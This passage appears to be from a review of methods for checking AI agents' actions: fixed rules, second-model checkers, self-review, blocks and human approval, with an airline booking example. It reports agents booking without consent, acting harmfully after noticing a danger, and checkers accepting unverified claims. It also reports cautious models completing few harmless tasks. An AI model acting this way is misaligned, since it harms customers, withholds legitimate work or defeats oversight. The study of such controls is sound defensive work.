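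Another Indian service offers a clearer view of what fixed rules add. Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month, and its nurses need to find the urgent ones quickly. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, compared several ways to do this with the same language model. In the version they now use, the model only extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and fixed rules decide whether the case is an emergency. The counts below follow from their published rates:

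| Who decides | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| The model, with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 |
| Fixed rules, using symptoms that the model extracts | 119 | 73 |

Fixed rules raised recall from 56.5% to 81.0%, but the model did about as well when it had the same rules in its prompt and made the decision itself. Missing information therefore seems to explain why the model had missed most of the emergencies that only the new version caught. Nobody had written down the clinicians' decision process for the model, and once the clinicians supplied it, the model could mostly apply it.

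Moving the decision into software made the mistakes easier to trace. In one missed emergency, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model extracted the right symptom, but the relevant rule covered only women enrolled in a programme for high-risk pregnancies. The clinicians could see that they needed to widen the rule. In a false alarm, someone asked a hypothetical question about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had trouble breathing. Changing the rules would not correct that, because the model made the error before the rules were applied.

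### Which losses rules can catch, and what they cost

Rules work best once the agent's decision has become a tool call with a flight, a date and a price. Software can compare those fields with a record and stop a wrong call, and it can read the database afterwards to find out what the call did. Both checks work whether the agent lacked a fact or failed to use it. Rules can also catch a failure to apply the policy if the software has access to every fact the policy depends on.

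Much of what matters to a customer isn't in a database field. The airline can check consent by matching two records if it uses a confirmation page. Otherwise, someone has to read the conversation and decide whether "looking for the cheapest seat" counts as a yes. Rules that depend on the conversation usually need a second model to make that judgment. But a confirmation page adds a step for every customer and may not be available to those who book by phone.

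Writing the rules can take little time. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three sets of tasks, mostly reading the policies and checking rules that a language model had drafted. They ended up with 24 rules for the airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for work with files and documents. Medical rules need more preparation. Noora Health's clinicians wrote 231 rules and a vocabulary that links 745 phrases to 184 symptoms.

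Leaving the work entirely to a language model would be risky. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A mistranslated rule can be worse than a missing one, because the software will apply it consistently and every action that passes will appear safe.

The overhead of these checks varies widely. Althoubi's command checks typically take under three milliseconds and need no language model. In conversations, Soteria makes a new plan at each turn, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On longer tasks that needed only one plan, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

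Rules also need regular maintenance. Noora Health's clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went into service in June 2026. They can do this without asking engineers to rerun an expensive evaluation, which lets them correct mistakes quickly. But a new rule can create false alarms, as did one that treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency. Testing each new rule on a sample of old messages first would be sensible.

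The airline would also have to keep its rules up to date. If it extended the cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, the old rule would block cancellations that customers were entitled to make. And if it gave the agent a rebooking tool that could charge the customer's card, a rule that covered only the original booking tool would let the agent do so without asking her.

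## Checking actions with a second model

Without a confirmation page, the airline's only record of a customer's consent is the conversation, so checking for consent requires interpreting what the customer and the agent wrote.

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the 43 requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy by the information needed to check them. Software can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation, from the tool call alone. The other 29, about two-thirds of the policy, depend on earlier events. But by the paper's own labels, ten of those need only a database record that ordinary software could look up, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The remaining 19, or 44% of the policy, depend on the conversation. They include offering travel insurance, asking why a customer wants to cancel, and getting an explicit yes.

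### How PolicyGuard checks a tool call

PolicyGuard puts a second language model between the agent and the airline's software. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the policy and writes a checklist for each tool that changes data. The checklist for the booking tool includes whether the agent offered insurance and received an answer, and whether the customer confirmed after seeing a full summary.

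When the agent only looks something up, PolicyGuard lets the call through unchecked. When the agent tries to book, cancel or change something, PolicyGuard intercepts the call and gives the checker the proposed call, the policy, the checklist and the conversation so far, including tool results. The checker marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. It is instructed to disregard facts that a customer asserts, such as account details, unless a tool result confirms them.

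A blocked call never reaches the database. The agent receives a message of one to three sentences that describes the missing step. For the Denver booking, it might be: "The customer has not confirmed this purchase. List the 3:40 flight, the $212 fare and the rule against changes, and ask whether she wants to book."

The checklists contain mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy and found that they covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and omitted one. The checklists also gave one free-bag allowance as three bags instead of four. The checker therefore treats the original policy as the authority and the checklist as a guide. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy and made every item on the checklist compulsory, the share of calls the checker blocked rose from 44% to 60%.

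### Results on 50 airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as solved only if the agent succeeded every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only 41% (0.8⁴). GPT 5.4 without a check succeeded in 64% of attempts, which would give a score of 17% if its failures were spread evenly over the tasks. It scored 46%, so it must tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

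In 24 of the tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26 it should make a change after completing the required steps. The checker was always the same model as the agent. The table also includes ToolGuard, a system from 2025 that turns a policy into code checks. The counts follow from the published rates:

| Agent | Check | Refusals solved, of 24 | Changes solved, of 26 | All tasks |
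|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

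Nearly all of PolicyGuard's benefit came from refusals. With the check, GPT 5.4 failed 21 of the 26 permitted changes at least once in four attempts, the same number as without it.

The agents had the policy in their instructions throughout. In six of the refusal tasks, GPT 5.4 sometimes broke a rule as the agent, but it never failed those tasks when GPT 5.4 was also the checker. This looks like a knowledge-action gap, if we measure knowledge by whether the model answers correctly when asked. But the checklist may explain part of the improvement, because it gives the checker the policy in a more convenient form. With the policy alone, Gemini's score on refusals didn't improve.

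ToolGuard lost points with Claude and Gemini because it blocked too many legitimate changes. It stopped between 71% and 79% of the three agents' attempted calls, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues explain that the guards they tested received no conversation history, but in a later paper they write that ToolGuard can use it. The results cover only one set of generated guards, and a better set might have lost fewer points.

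Results outside the airline tasks were much weaker. With GPT 5.4, using PolicyGuard instead of no check solved one more of 114 customer service tasks for a shop and one more of 114 for a phone company.

The checks add a modest amount of time and expense. For GPT 5.4, they lengthened the average airline conversation from 32 to 45 seconds and raised its cost by about one cent.

### What the checker needs from the conversation

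In another test, Kang and colleagues hid the conversation between the agent and the customer from the checker, leaving only tool calls and their results. The checker, which had the policy but no checklist, blocked every change in all 104 runs of the tasks that required a change. With the conversation restored, 26% of those runs succeeded.

Hiding the conversation had improved the score on refusals from 22 to 23 of the 24 tasks, so that score means little without the score for permitted changes. Even the 26% was poor, since GPT 5.4 succeeded in 43% of the same runs with no check. Adding the checklist raised the figure to 44%.

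Kang and colleagues also prove that a check without the history has an unavoidable error. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it and p the probability that the call follows the policy, given both. If the check scores each call between 0 and 1, the lowest average squared error it can reach from A alone is:

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the penalty for not having that history. If 60 of 100 bookings with identical calls follow a clear yes and 40 don't, the conversation shows which are which, so the first term is zero. Since p is 1 for the 60 and 0 for the 40, the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A check that receives only the call can do no better than score every booking 0.6.

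### How far to trust the gains

Each task is worth two percentage points, so PolicyGuard's improvements amount to six tasks for GPT 5.4, three for Claude and six for Gemini. The 95% interval for GPT 5.4 runs from 2 to 24 points, and Gemini's starts at zero. Kang and colleagues give no interval for Claude's success in all four trials. They ran four more trials with Claude and found that its average success rate, a different measure, rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

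Several differences between versions could also be due to chance. The interval for PolicyGuard's advantage over ToolGuard with GPT 5.4 includes zero, as do the intervals for the checklist's added value with Claude and Gemini.

The evidence for PolicyGuard is stronger when Kang and colleagues pool the results from all three agents. With PolicyGuard, the agents solved 20 tasks that they failed without it, and failed five that they solved without it. The split was 13 to 0 on tasks that required a refusal, but only 7 to 5 on tasks that required a permitted change. The pooled test treats these 25 differences as independent, but all three agents faced the same 50 tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 25 independent differences would be.

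Agents also break some procedures in ways the task score doesn't measure. In tasks that called for changing records, Kang and colleagues counted how often an agent made a change without first doing a required look-up. PolicyGuard lowered that share from 14.7% to 4.2% of changes for Claude, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4.

### Code for the records and questions for the conversation

Two differences may explain why PolicyGuard produced these gains when Nguyen found that models did worse after verifying their own actions. Most of the failures in Nguyen involved time or arithmetic, and judging whether a customer agreed to a summary takes no arithmetic. PolicyGuard also used a separate checker.

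PolicyGuard itself made errors of the kind Nguyen describes. In one run, Claude as the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and Claude as the checker accepted the claim. The booking software then rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

The airline could divide the work by where the evidence is:

| Condition | Evidence | Suitable check |
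|---|---|---|
| No more than five passengers | The tool call | Code |
| Booked within the last 24 hours | The booking record and a clock | Code |
| The gift card covers the fare difference | The card's balance and both fares | Code |
| The customer declined insurance | The conversation | A model |
| The customer agreed after seeing the full details | The conversation | A model, or code if there is a confirmation page |

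*VReAct* makes the same division and uses the model only for a question that can't be resolved with a fixed check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) supports using code for the rest. It reports that fixed checks before execution raised success rates by preventing forbidden changes.

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) tested JevAct, which combines the two. A language model turns the policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions. The code checks dates, amounts and counts against earlier tool results. The questions go to Kev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. If an action fails a check, the agent gets up to two chances to revise it, and the next attempt goes through unchecked, so JevAct can't always stop a bad action.

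On the same 50 airline tasks, the results were mixed. The figures are the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Agent | No check | JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 66% |

One experiment tested the two parts of the check separately, running each task once with GPT-4.1. The agent succeeded in 50% of tasks without a check, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Most of the improvement came from the code, and adding the questions to it led to only two more successes. This fits Nguyen's results, though one run per task is too few to measure the questions' contribution precisely.

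Code helped here but hurt two of the three agents that used ToolGuard. One likely reason is that JevAct's code reports a violation only when the records make it certain, and leaves Kev to judge anything that depends on what the customer said or wanted.

JevAct also flags few calls. On 260 labelled calls, Kev's questions flagged 32 of the 101 bad ones (32% recall) and two of the 159 good ones (a 1.3% false-positive rate). PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4 intervened far more often, blocking 95 of the 233 calls in tasks that required a change. Some of those blocks were justified, because an agent can attempt a permitted change too early.

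Another 42 of the 101 bad calls broke none of the rules that the questions check. *Think Before You Act* explains that the questions cover the policy, not the customer's request. An agent could follow every rule and still book an eligible ticket for the wrong day.

### Checking before the agent proposes an action

PolicyGuard checks only calls that change data, so it can't catch an agent that promises a customer a refund and never calls the refund tool. The phone company's policy requires the agent to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a fix and confirm that it worked. PolicyGuard can't check many of these steps because they don't change the company's records.

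*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, August 2026) moves the check earlier with a system, PolicyGuide, that turns the policy into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, a second model works out which steps the conversation has completed, finds the first unfinished one and tells the agent what that step requires. Software stores the position in the flowchart, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

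With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide raised the share of phone-company tasks solved in all four trials from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% for PolicyGuard. Its gains on airline tasks were smaller. It scored 62% with GPT 5.4, four points above PolicyGuard. It led by eight points with Gemini, and the two systems tied when run with Claude. PolicyGuide was slightly worse at refusals, solving 22 of 24 with GPT 5.4 and Gemini, while PolicyGuard solved all 24.

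Kang and colleagues also gave the flowchart directly to the agent and removed the second model. In all three settings, the agent did no better on tasks that required a change than it had without the flowchart. In the shop, its overall score fell from 57.5% to 35%. So having the procedure in its context wasn't enough, and the improvement depended on something outside the agent keeping track of the next step.

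The guide's enforcement is weak because it blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but lets an immediate repeat through. It also costs about $0.40 per conversation, which an airline might accept for a complicated refund but perhaps not for every question about luggage.

### Self-checking and shared errors

A simpler alternative is to ask the agent to review its own proposed changes. Kang and colleagues tried this in the PolicyGuard study by returning each change to the agent, GPT 5.4, with the same policy and checklist that the separate checker received. The agent solved 50% of the airline tasks this way, compared with 46% without any check and 58% with the separate checker.

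Self-checking and separate checking differ by four tasks, all of them refusals. Even if the two methods had matched on every other task, a four-to-nothing split would occur by chance one time in eight. Kang and colleagues also tested only one model and one way of asking, so the result is only weak evidence that separation helps.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers never to let a model judge its own output, because it will be lenient, and recommends a different and often stronger model as the checker. It offers no measurements to support this advice. Using a separate session with the same model is a partial solution, because the checker starts without the agent's plan but has the same training and may misread the same sentence in the same way.

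Suppose the booking agent makes ten purchases without consent. In six, it never considers whether the customer agreed. In the other four, it interprets "looking for the cheapest seat" as consent. A checker built on the same model could catch the first six if asked whether the customer agreed. If it misreads the sentence as the agent did, it will approve the other four, so its recall will be 60%. A checker that also caught the first six but misread only one of the other four would have a recall of 90%. A same-model checker is thus most useful when the agent had the information but didn't use it, and least useful when the agent misunderstood the conversation.

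The checker also has an easier job than the agent. The agent has to keep a conversation going, find flights, remember the rules and decide what to do next, while the checker only has to check one proposed call against a list of conditions just before the call takes effect. GPT 5.4-mini solved only 20% of the airline tasks as an agent, but when it served as PolicyGuard's checker, it raised the score of the much stronger GPT 5.4 from 46% to 52%, though that is a gain of only three tasks.

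Some agents may benefit more from the interruption than from the verdict. *Think Before You Act* tested sending every proposed change back to the agent once without judging it. With GPT-4.1, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs only from 26% to 28%, compared with 40% with JevAct. With gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 32% to 42% under either method. That model seems to have been able to correct itself already and to have needed only a chance to do so.

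The same study allows a rough comparison of checkers from the same and different families, since several models took turns answering JevAct's questions. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a check, 67.3% when it answered the questions itself, and 72.0% when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. Haiku succeeded in 55.3% of runs without a check, 65.3% with itself as the checker, and 66.0% with GPT-4.1. A checker from another company did only slightly better both times, and self-checking gave most of the improvement.

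Choosing a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes, either. *Think Before You Act* cites Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that the errors of Jev, the commercial decision model Kev is patterned on, overlapped with those of ordinary language models used as judges.

A checker can also miss an error by relying on the agent's unverified claims. In one PolicyGuard run, Gemini served as both agent and checker. The agent's output listed a flight on the requested date, and the checker accepted it without a supporting search result, but the booking software couldn't find the flight. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the checker do its own look-ups, which would help whichever model it ran on.

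### A manager for a vending machine

Anthropic has tried a supervising model in a real but very small business. In 2025 it had Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius for the project, run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius priced metal cubes without doing any research and sold them at a loss. It also stated a correct conclusion and didn't keep to it. According to Anthropic, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes after an employee questioned them, but was offering them again within days.

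Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two remedies from the second phase. One was an instruction to check prices and delivery times with research tools before answering a request for a new product. The other was a second model, called Seymour Cash, which acted as manager. It set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

Anthropic counts the procedure among its most effective changes. Quoted prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but Claudius was only prompted to do so and could still have skipped the look-up.

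The manager's record was worse. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic concludes that the manager wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. It says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

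One incident shows how both could miss the same problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the manager, which ran on the same model, were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Once it had this information, the manager cancelled the plan.

A look-up gave Claudius a supplier's actual price, while the manager mostly gave it a second judgement. PolicyGuard's checker had a written policy and a checklist to apply, but the manager had sales targets and wide discretion over which reasons justified a refund.

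This is an observation, not an experiment. Anthropic also switched to newer models, showed Claudius what each item in stock had cost, and improved its prompts. By then, Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

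## What happens after a check fails, and how much of the gap it closes

Suppose a check on the Denver booking returns a failing verdict. The customer still has no ticket, and nobody has asked her whether she wants the $212 seat. What happens next depends on what the airline has connected to the verdict:

| Response | In the Denver booking | What the outcome still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A note | The agent reads "The customer has not confirmed this purchase" and may still book | Whether the agent uses the note |
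| A forced revision | Software rejects the agent's output and requires a new one | Whether the new output is better |
| A block | The booking tool refuses the call | Whether the agent finds the right way to continue |
| A referral | A member of staff approves or rejects the call | Whether that person notices the problem |

A system can combine these responses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a programming agent whose commands go through a classifier. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve commands by hand.

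### A note to the model

A note can supply a fact that the agent lacked, but an agent that already had the fact may fail to use it again.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The session is in a 40 °C hot tub, but that detail is on a different page. Neither page is alarming by itself, so the agent has to put the two facts together before it confirms the booking.

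The agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led them to it. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 still carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. The agents flagged the danger when Zhou and colleagues asked them about the same pages. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, one version of DeepSeek stated the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking anyway.

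Zhou and colleagues then added one sentence that stated the danger explicitly. When it was in the user's instruction, the same group of models acted harmfully in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. The same sentence was much less effective when the agent read it on screen in the colleague's email. Missing information can't explain that difference. Agents seem to give more weight to what their user tells them, which is sensible because anyone can send an email. But a checker's note may have the same weakness as the email if it arrives as another tool result.

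The most cautious models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, had much less of this problem, acting harmfully in at most 3.6% of runs. However, three of the five configurations of these models completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they were safer partly because they did less.

### A forced revision

An agent can ignore a note that a check failed. Software can prevent this by rejecting the output and requiring a new one, though the new output may still be wrong.

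*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often revision succeeds under almost ideal conditions. One model tried to solve a problem. If it failed, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but software masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The first model then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in context, for up to ten rounds. The tests covered nine tasks and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

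Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points, or about five to eight problems, below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the errors that the two versions of Claude never corrected. Depending on the task, it classified 62.8% to 100% of them as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't incorporate it. Most of the others came from poor feedback.

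"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. A model that lacks the ability to do a step in a proof will fail however clearly someone points to that step. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence that models leave information unused. MMLU, one of the tests, offers four options, so a model that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Instead, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options.

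Jiang and colleagues had the model produce 25 answers at a time and used ordinary software to discard any it had already tried. Accuracy improved but remained below the target. They found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning explained the problem.

A 2026 successor asks how much of the improvement comes from the feedback at all. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts at each problem. The figures are the average share solved by the tenth attempt:

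| Problems | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

In mathematics, feedback from the best teacher raised accuracy by 36.9 points over the first attempt, but retrying without feedback raised it by 20.7, so more than half of the apparent benefit of feedback came from the extra attempts. The figures in the last column are also slightly inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

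The results depended more on which model received the feedback than on which model gave it. An airline with a poor agent may therefore gain little from a better checker. It also has little reason to allow many revisions, because the second attempt alone produced 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain.

More capable models have the same difficulty. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard reasoning problems and found that they still gave many wrong answers after repeated feedback.

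Feedback works better when it names a specific fault in an otherwise usable answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of the faults in natural data with the user's feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The models could evidently correct many faults that they didn't find by themselves.

False alarms are a particular danger because a model may respond by changing a correct answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. Suppose a check flags 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones with only the message "this is wrong". At those rates, the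 model would correct about three answers and spoil 10 to 14.

### A block

A block prevents the unwanted purchase, but the agent still has to describe the ticket, ask the customer and try again before she can get to Denver. PolicyGuard helped mostly with refusals, where no further step was needed.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, compared two kinds of block on the customer service tasks in τ²-Bench. One told the agent only that its call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The agents were five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion weights:

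| | No check | Bare block | Block with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later completed properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

No call that broke the formal rules took effect with either block. The block without an explanation clearly reduced the number of completed tasks. The reduction with an explanation could have been due to chance, but so could the difference between the two blocks.

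The recovery rates of 5.5% and 9.1% are misleadingly low because they count some blocked actions that the policy never allows, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The agent was right not to complete those. A fairer rate would count only the actions that the agent could have made acceptable.

Agents often responded to a bare block by repeating the same call. Work on much smaller models suggests one reason. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave models with at most 1.7 billion parameters a choice of four tool calls. Once a failed call and its error message were in the context, the probability of repeating that call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of the message that followed it.

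Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the whole attempt produced the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had led to the mistake. The booking tool's refusal should therefore include the reason, which is that the customer's confirmation is missing. The airline could also test whether leaving out the text of the rejected call helps its own, larger model.

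Software can sometimes propose a correction. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that their rules had rejected because of a particular value and searched for a permitted alternative to each. They found one for 88. Most of these alternatives would have sent a refund to the original payment method, but 18 would have charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, which the policy allows but the customer may not want. They ran the search after the experiment, so no agent received these suggestions.

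How often an agent recovers from a failed check varies widely between systems. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a defence against manipulated instructions stopped 13 unauthorised actions, and the agent went on to complete the authorised action in 12 of those cases. The defence also stopped nine actions the agent was entitled to take, and the agent achieved the intended result in none of those cases.

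*TACT-Bench* (2026) reports larger numbers for harmless conversations. A guard that works through a checklist blocked 322 authorised calls, of which 175 later went through and 147 never did. Many of the 175 may have been useful delays, since the guard was waiting for a step such as the customer's confirmation. But the 147 calls that never went through occurred in 101 conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed.

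### A referral to a person

Staff can find out things that neither the agent nor the check can, for example by phoning the customer. But they have to notice that something needs attention, and people who review AI output often don't.

Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

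Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, but the comparison favours the classifier in some ways. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The announcement also omits how many safe commands the classifier blocked, which can be a large share. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired dangerous commands with safe versions, and one automatic approver blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. When it also received a report of what each command would do, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and only 1.0% of the safe ones.

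People need the same kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This may be partly because users can see from a plan what the agent intends to achieve.

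Careful reviewers also miss errors when the output looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a programming agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed all the visible tests. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

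A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but they suggest that staff may do better if they receive only the actions that failed a check, with the reason, than if they must approve every booking.

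The reason could also mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A referral that shows the conversation and the policy may therefore be safer than one that recommends an answer.

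Review has worked better when experts had a case to study. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually identified such details when working with the model, but the 6.5% excludes any that nobody noticed. The model corrected itself when asked about these details. It may have had the right information all along, or it may have changed its answer because it was challenged, as the chemistry models did.

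### A worked case with 1,000 actions

The airline has to follow each action to its outcome to find out how much a check achieves. Suppose its agent proposes 1,000 actions, and independent reviewers judge 900 right and 100 wrong (all the figures in this case are invented). Of the 100 wrong actions, 70 make up the knowledge-action gap, because the model gives the correct answer when someone asks it about the relevant fact in a separate session.

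The check has access to evidence of 60 of the wrong actions and blocks 50 of them. The agent then finds the right action in 30 of those 50 cases, 24 of which are among the 70. The check also blocks 45 of the 900 right actions, and the agent never completes nine of those.

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right action completed | 900 | 921 |
| Wrong action carried out | 100 | 50 |
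| No action completed | 0 | 29 |

Three measures follow:

reduction in wrong actions = 50 / 100 = 50%

change in right completions = 30 − 9 = +21

share of the gap closed = 24 / 70 = 34%

The check's recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is 5% (45 of 900). Nothing happened for 29 customers. The check prevented a wrong action for 20 of them, and the other nine should have received what they asked for.

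Reports should give all three measures because a check can score well on any one of them and still do badly on another. A gate that refused every action would prevent every wrong action but lose 900 right completions. A different check might repair all 30 cases in which the model lacked the fact and none of the other 70. It would add 30 right completions, more than the airline's check does, but close none of the gap.

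Here the airline would gain more from a clearer refusal message or a better agent than from a more sensitive check. If the check caught all 60 of the wrong actions it has evidence for, and the agent still repaired 60% of them, the agent would make six more repairs. If the agent instead repaired every action that the check already catches, it would make 20 more.

The second measure can turn negative when errors are rare, for the same reason that most flags on a mostly true answer are false alarms. If only ten of the 1,000 actions were wrong and all the rates stayed the same, the agent would repair three actions and lose about ten right ones. At these rates, the check lowers the number of right completions whenever fewer than about 32 actions in 1,000 are wrong.

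The airline needs labels that don't come from the check, because otherwise the 50 wrong actions the check missed would count as right. It also needs many cases, because 24 repairs out of 70 give a 95% interval of about 24% to 46% for the share of the gap closed.

### Comparing the check with a second attempt

The agent might have made some of those 24 repairs without the external check. To find out, the airline can run the same 1,000 cases again and ask the agent to review each action before taking it. If the agent corrects 15 of the 70 this way, the external check adds nine repairs, or 13% of the gap.

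A test of whether a verifier's feedback helps should give the system the same number of attempts with and without that feedback. *DeFAb* (2026) proposes a fair design for this test but reports no results yet. Each version of the system gets one revision, but only one version receives the verifier's explanation of what was wrong. The plan also counts the answers that a revision makes worse.

Longer reasoning can greatly reduce harmful actions even without an external check. In Zhou and colleagues' study, general-purpose models carried out 70.9% to 91.6% of the harmful actions when they didn't reason first, and 17.5% to 51.9% when they did. The remaining failures were still far too common for an agent that spends customers' money.

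Self-review might repair as many actions as the external check and still be less safe. In the worked case, the gate stops 20 wrong actions that the agent can't repair, but an agent that reviews itself and remains confident will carry them out. The airline therefore needs all three measures for each version.

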